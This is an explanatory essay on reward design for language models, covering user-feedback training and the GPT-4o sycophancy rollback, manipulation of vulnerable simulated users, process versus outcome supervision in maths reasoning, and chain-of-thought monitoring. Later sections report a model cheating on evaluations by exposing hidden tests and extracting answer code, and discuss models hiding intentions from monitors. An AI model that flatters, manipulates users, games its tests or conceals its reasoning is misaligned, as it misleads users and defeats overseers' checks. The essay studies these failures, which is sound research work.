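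The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases.

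The tests before the release had much the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began fully withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument, since flattery can please a user at first and later lead to a bad decision. It is weaker evidence than their experiment because OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings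 from that of the other changes.

The company said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would count some later states, but satisfaction is still a person's reaction, and a user who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years.

### Rating the whole conversation

A designer can make ratings reflect more of a reply's consequences by treating each reply as one step in a longer episode. Suppose a user asks for an email to a landlord without explaining the problem. The chatbot can write a draft at once or ask what happened. A rater who sees only this reply gives the draft 6 and the question 4, because the question leaves the user with nothing to send. If the conversation continues, the immediate draft needs several corrections and leads to an email rated 5, while the question leads to one rated 9. Training on ratings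 of single replies therefore favours the draft, but training on a rating of the finished conversation favours the question. The algorithm credits the question for the later result, so the rater doesn't have to predict it.

This form of RLHF gives earlier replies credit for how the conversation turned out, just as InstructGPT's gave earlier tokens credit for how the reply turned out. The user's messages come between the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot also gets credit for the answers it elicits. The rater still has to imagine what the user does after the conversation ends.

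If each turn's rating already accounts for how the rest of the conversation is likely to go, adding up the ratings can reward a chatbot for prolonging the conversation, just as adding up approvals can. A single rating at the end avoids this, but gives the algorithm less information about which turns helped.

Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that works across turns would let a language model improve from the long-term outcomes it experiences. They think designers should fit such a reward by assuming that people judge by regret, but the estimates this requires are hard to make for a language model.

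Real conversations are also slow and expensive to collect. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, therefore simulates how a user might continue the conversation and scores a reply by how the simulated conversations turn out. As in RLHS, the score depends on a computer's forecast of the reply's effects rather than on effects observed in a real user.

### Training on the reactions of people the system can influence

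If later reactions count towards the reward, a chatbot can get more reward by changing how users react. It may do this by solving their problems, or by making them dependent, misinformed or easier to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users, and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

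Training can reward a chatbot for manipulating vulnerable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose they make up 2 per cent of users. Honest answers get an average rating of 0.8 from both groups, while manipulative answers get 1 from vulnerable users and 0.3 from the rest. A chatbot that manipulates everyone averages 0.98·0.3 + 0.02·1 = 0.314, so training discourages it. But a language model reads each user's message before it answers. If the message reveals that the user is vulnerable, the model is in a different state, where manipulation gets 1 instead of 0.8. A chatbot that manipulates only these users averages 0.98·0.8 + 0.02·1 = 0.804, slightly more than the 0.8 it would get by being honest with everyone.

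This average is barely higher than the honest chatbot's 0.8, so the problem is hard to see in overall figures. A trial like the one OpenAI ran before releasing its GPT-4o update would show users about as happy as before. Williams and Carroll also consider two remedies, further safety training and a second language model that filters out problematic answers. Neither stops vulnerable users from giving manipulative answers higher ratings, and the filter can only remove answers it recognises as problematic.

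Ending the episode after each reply limits this influence, because the chatbot gets no credit for preparing a user over several turns. MONA aims for this protection, but it does nothing about a single reply that flatters. RLHS offers a different protection when the result is a fact that the conversation can't alter, such as a television's resolution. But many of the effects people want from a chatbot are changes in the user. A good tutor and a flatterer both make a pupil more confident, and if both pupils later say they are pleased, the training algorithm can't use their ratings to tell the tutor from the flatterer.

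## Rating reasoning steps and rating final answers

A language model often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Outcome supervision rates only the final result, such as the number at the end of a maths solution, while process supervision rates each step of the reasoning. Mathematics is convenient for studying this difference because a program can check the answer immediately. If the steps are actions and the answer is their consequence, the difference looks like the one between rating actions and rating consequences. But some step ratings are calculated from final answers, so they may still measure what follows the step.

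### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The DeepMind team, which included two of the researchers behind decoupled approval, used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. In the most outcome-based version, a language model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people.

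The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, people checked 200 solutions with right answers per model. At test time the model generated 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model is trained on labels for whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model is trained on labels for the steps.

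| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

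Training on right answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. For example, one problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

The outcome reward model reduced trace error more than its training would suggest. Its predictions for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. When they trained the model that writes the solutions on those the reward model scored highest, instead of on all solutions with right answers, trace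 error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

They warn that this result may not carry over to other subjects. A wrong step in a maths problem usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. The trace error rates are also imprecise. The lowest in the study, 3.4 per cent, could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8 per cent, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

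### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder set of problems. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities and picked the solution with the highest product. Its choice had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The outcome reward model did much worse, and only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

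The two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, while the people labelling steps mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had rated highly. To compare different kinds of label on the same solutions, the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. Step labels again did best, even against outcome labels that counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. The gap therefore can't be due only to outcome labels rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

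Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to credit assignment. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, an outcome label marks only the whole solution as wrong, while step labels mark the first six steps as sound and the seventh as wrong. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap in final answers because Uesato's team had far fewer step labels.

Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels help a reward model recognise good solutions. They didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what a model would learn from training on the reward model's scores.

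### A label of 0.6 for an invalid step

Human step labels mostly rate the action. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and as positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Progress concerns what the step leads to, but requiring it for a good rating made little difference to the results. The process reward model scored 78.2 per cent when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4 per cent when they counted as bad.

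Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake, which could be a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the solution. To identify the second kind, a rater has to predict whether the step would need to be undone. The researchers then labelled every step after that mistake incorrect, even if it followed correctly from the one before, so each label applies to the reasoning so far rather than the latest step alone.

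Because human labels are expensive, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates labels for reasoning steps instead. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks each final answer. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

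Suppose a problem asks for 8 × 16/64, which is 2. One solution cancels the 6 in 16 with the 6 in 64 and writes 1/4. The step is invalid, although 16/64 happens to equal 1/4, and 6 of 10 completions from there reach 2. Another solution correctly reduces 16/64 to 8/32. This leaves more work, and 5 of 10 completions reach 2.

| Step | Human label for validity | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
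| Cancel the 6s | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reduce to 8/32 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The soft label estimates the step's action value, where the reward is 1 for a right answer and the policy is the model that completes the solution. It measures what tends to follow the step, so an accurate label can still be higher for an invalid step than for a valid one.

A step's label also depends on how good the completing model is. If a good first step leads that model to the correct answer only one time in 20, all eight completions will fail about 66 per cent of the time, and the step will be labelled 0. A mistaken step can also get a hard label of 1. If the model recovers from the mistake one time in ten, the step has a 34 per cent chance of that label with four completions and a 57 per cent chance with eight. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements of 160 steps, the two agreed 86 per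 cent of the time with four completions, and less often with more.

The team nevertheless trained on hard labels because they were more convenient, and found that soft labels made little difference. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step scores raised the MATH accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3. These figures measure only final-answer accuracy, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more valid.

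Later methods calculate the rating differently. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on the percentages themselves. *AutoPSV* (2024) labels a step by how much it changes the estimated chance of a right answer, which comes closer to measuring the step's own contribution. But if that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the 6s are cancelled, the invalid step still gets credit.

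Computers can also check validity directly in some subjects. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs in ordinary language. Most of what the email agent does can't be checked this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, and researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

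### Recovering step rewards from totals

Outcome labels may contain more information about steps than they seem to. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two sets of recorded runs. One lists the true reward at every step, and the other lists only the total for each run. They fit a reward function to the totals by least squares and then use it to fill in the missing step rewards. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) is its expected return under the fitted rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

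|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant · H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest value, over all pairs of state and action, of how often π reaches the pair divided by how often the policy that collected the data did.

The theorem assumes that each step's reward depends only on its state and action, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It is only useful if C is reasonably small, in which case outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor that grows as a power of H. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice between the two probably comes from the algorithms. They prove a similar result for comparisons between whole runs, as in RLHF, but its error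 bound grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards.

Earlier analyses suggested that the gap could be exponential. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two options each, the recorded policy chose at random, and the policy of interest always takes the first option. At each step, the policy of interest takes that option twice as often as the recorded policy, so C is 2. But it produces the full run of 20 first options about a million times as often, so a method that had to cover whole runs would need correspondingly more data.

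When a reward function is fitted to totals, its errors on individual steps can cancel. It might overrate the first step and underrate the second by the same amount. But if two first steps lead to the same state, the second reward can't make up for an error in only one of them, because it doesn't depend on which came first. That error will show up in some of the totals. Errors that cancel in every run act like potential-based shaping and don't affect which policy is best.

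This argument depends on different runs passing through the same states, which rarely happens when a language model's state is all the text so far. In the example, C is also about a million if the state records every earlier choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of whole runs. The guarantee is still similar for the two kinds of supervision, but it may require an impractical amount of data for both.

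The theorem also doesn't compare human validity labels with checks of the final answer. The step rewards in the theorem add up to the outcome. If the only true reward is for a right answer, every step before the last has a reward of 0, and listing those zeros adds no information. But a human label that marks "2 days in a day" as false contains information that the correct answer, 12, does not.

### Adding up the ratings of steps

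Jia and colleagues also ask which step ratings an algorithm can safely add up. They prove that the advantages of any policy μ will do, even if μ is poor. With γ = 1, each advantage is the step's reward plus the change in the state's value under μ. Over a run of another policy π, these changes cancel except at the two ends, so that on average

sum of μ's advantages = J(π) − J(μ)

Since J(μ) is fixed, the policy with the highest sum of advantages also has the highest true return, which is not guaranteed for the policy with the highest sum of action values. When the advantages are estimates, the guarantee holds only if they are accurate on average for data that cover the states and actions any policy might reach, and if training comes close to maximising their sum.

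Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps and can start with either a familiar method or a substitution. After the familiar method, any second step succeeds 80 per cent of the time. After the substitution, one second step always succeeds and the other always fails. The completing model chooses at random at both steps, so it succeeds 65 per cent of the time overall. The table assumes that the model in training chooses the right second step after the substitution.

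| First step | Action values | Sum | Advantages | Sum | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.8, then 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.15, then 0 | +0.15 | 80% |
| Substitution | 0.5, then 1 | 1.5 | −0.15, then +0.5 | +0.35 | 100% |

If the algorithm adds up action values, it favours the familiar method because it counts that method's early promise twice. If it adds up advantages instead, it favours the substitution, because the first step, despite its negative rating, makes the later +0.5 possible.

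Training on the sum of step ratings rewards a step for raising later ratings, whether or not those ratings are deserved. Suppose a solution opens with a vague definition and loses 0.2 points for it, but the vagueness hides an error and raises the ratings of three later steps by 0.5 each. The definition raises the total by 1.3 points, so training reinforces it. Sums can also reward padding a solution with extra valid steps, just as they can reward a chatbot for prolonging a conversation.

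In one of their versions, Uesato and colleagues avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the solution continued from there. Like the myopic training in MONA, this gives a step no credit for later ratings. The drawback, as the table shows, is that a model that picks the step with the highest immediate advantage starts with the familiar method and succeeds 80 per cent of the time instead of always. To prevent that choice, the rater would have to foresee that the model will make the right second step.

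### Rewards from a checking program

Since these comparisons, researchers have also trained language models directly on answers that a program can check, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, as an example. This method doesn't need a learned reward model, which the policy could exploit. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, using a process reward model to rate the steps brings that weakness back. The paper proposes having a program also check whether each step returns the expected type of result. Such a check can confirm that a step returned a date, but not necessarily that it was the right date.

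A model can also exploit a program that checks its results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

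METR summarises a model's performance as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They come from a test, not from training, but a training process that scored only the results would have rewarded the cheating that raises the estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270.

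### Reasoning that graders don't read

One response would be to have a grader read the chain of thought and penalise plans to cheat. OpenAI avoids doing this during reinforcement learning, and METR lists that choice among the company's good safety practices because it reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. If training penalises a model for writing that it will look for the hidden tests, the model may stop cheating, or it may cheat without writing about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when training has taught a model to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers, the chain of thought can still reveal it. A separate program can then read the reasoning and flag the intention, provided the reasoning stays informative.

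This conflicts with Lightman and colleagues' argument that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning people endorse. Their argument works if rating the written steps changes how the model reaches its answers. If the ratings change only what the model writes, they make the reasoning look better and remove a way of detecting problems. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning need not match what happens inside the network, especially when a model might deceive.

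Leaving the chain of thought unrated doesn't protect it completely, because the reward for the final answer still reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models at the time did not seem to make their reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI has also accidentally broken its own rule against rating the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how automated graders read the chain of thought during part of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with its analysis.

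METR approves of the practice, but OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. It found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.
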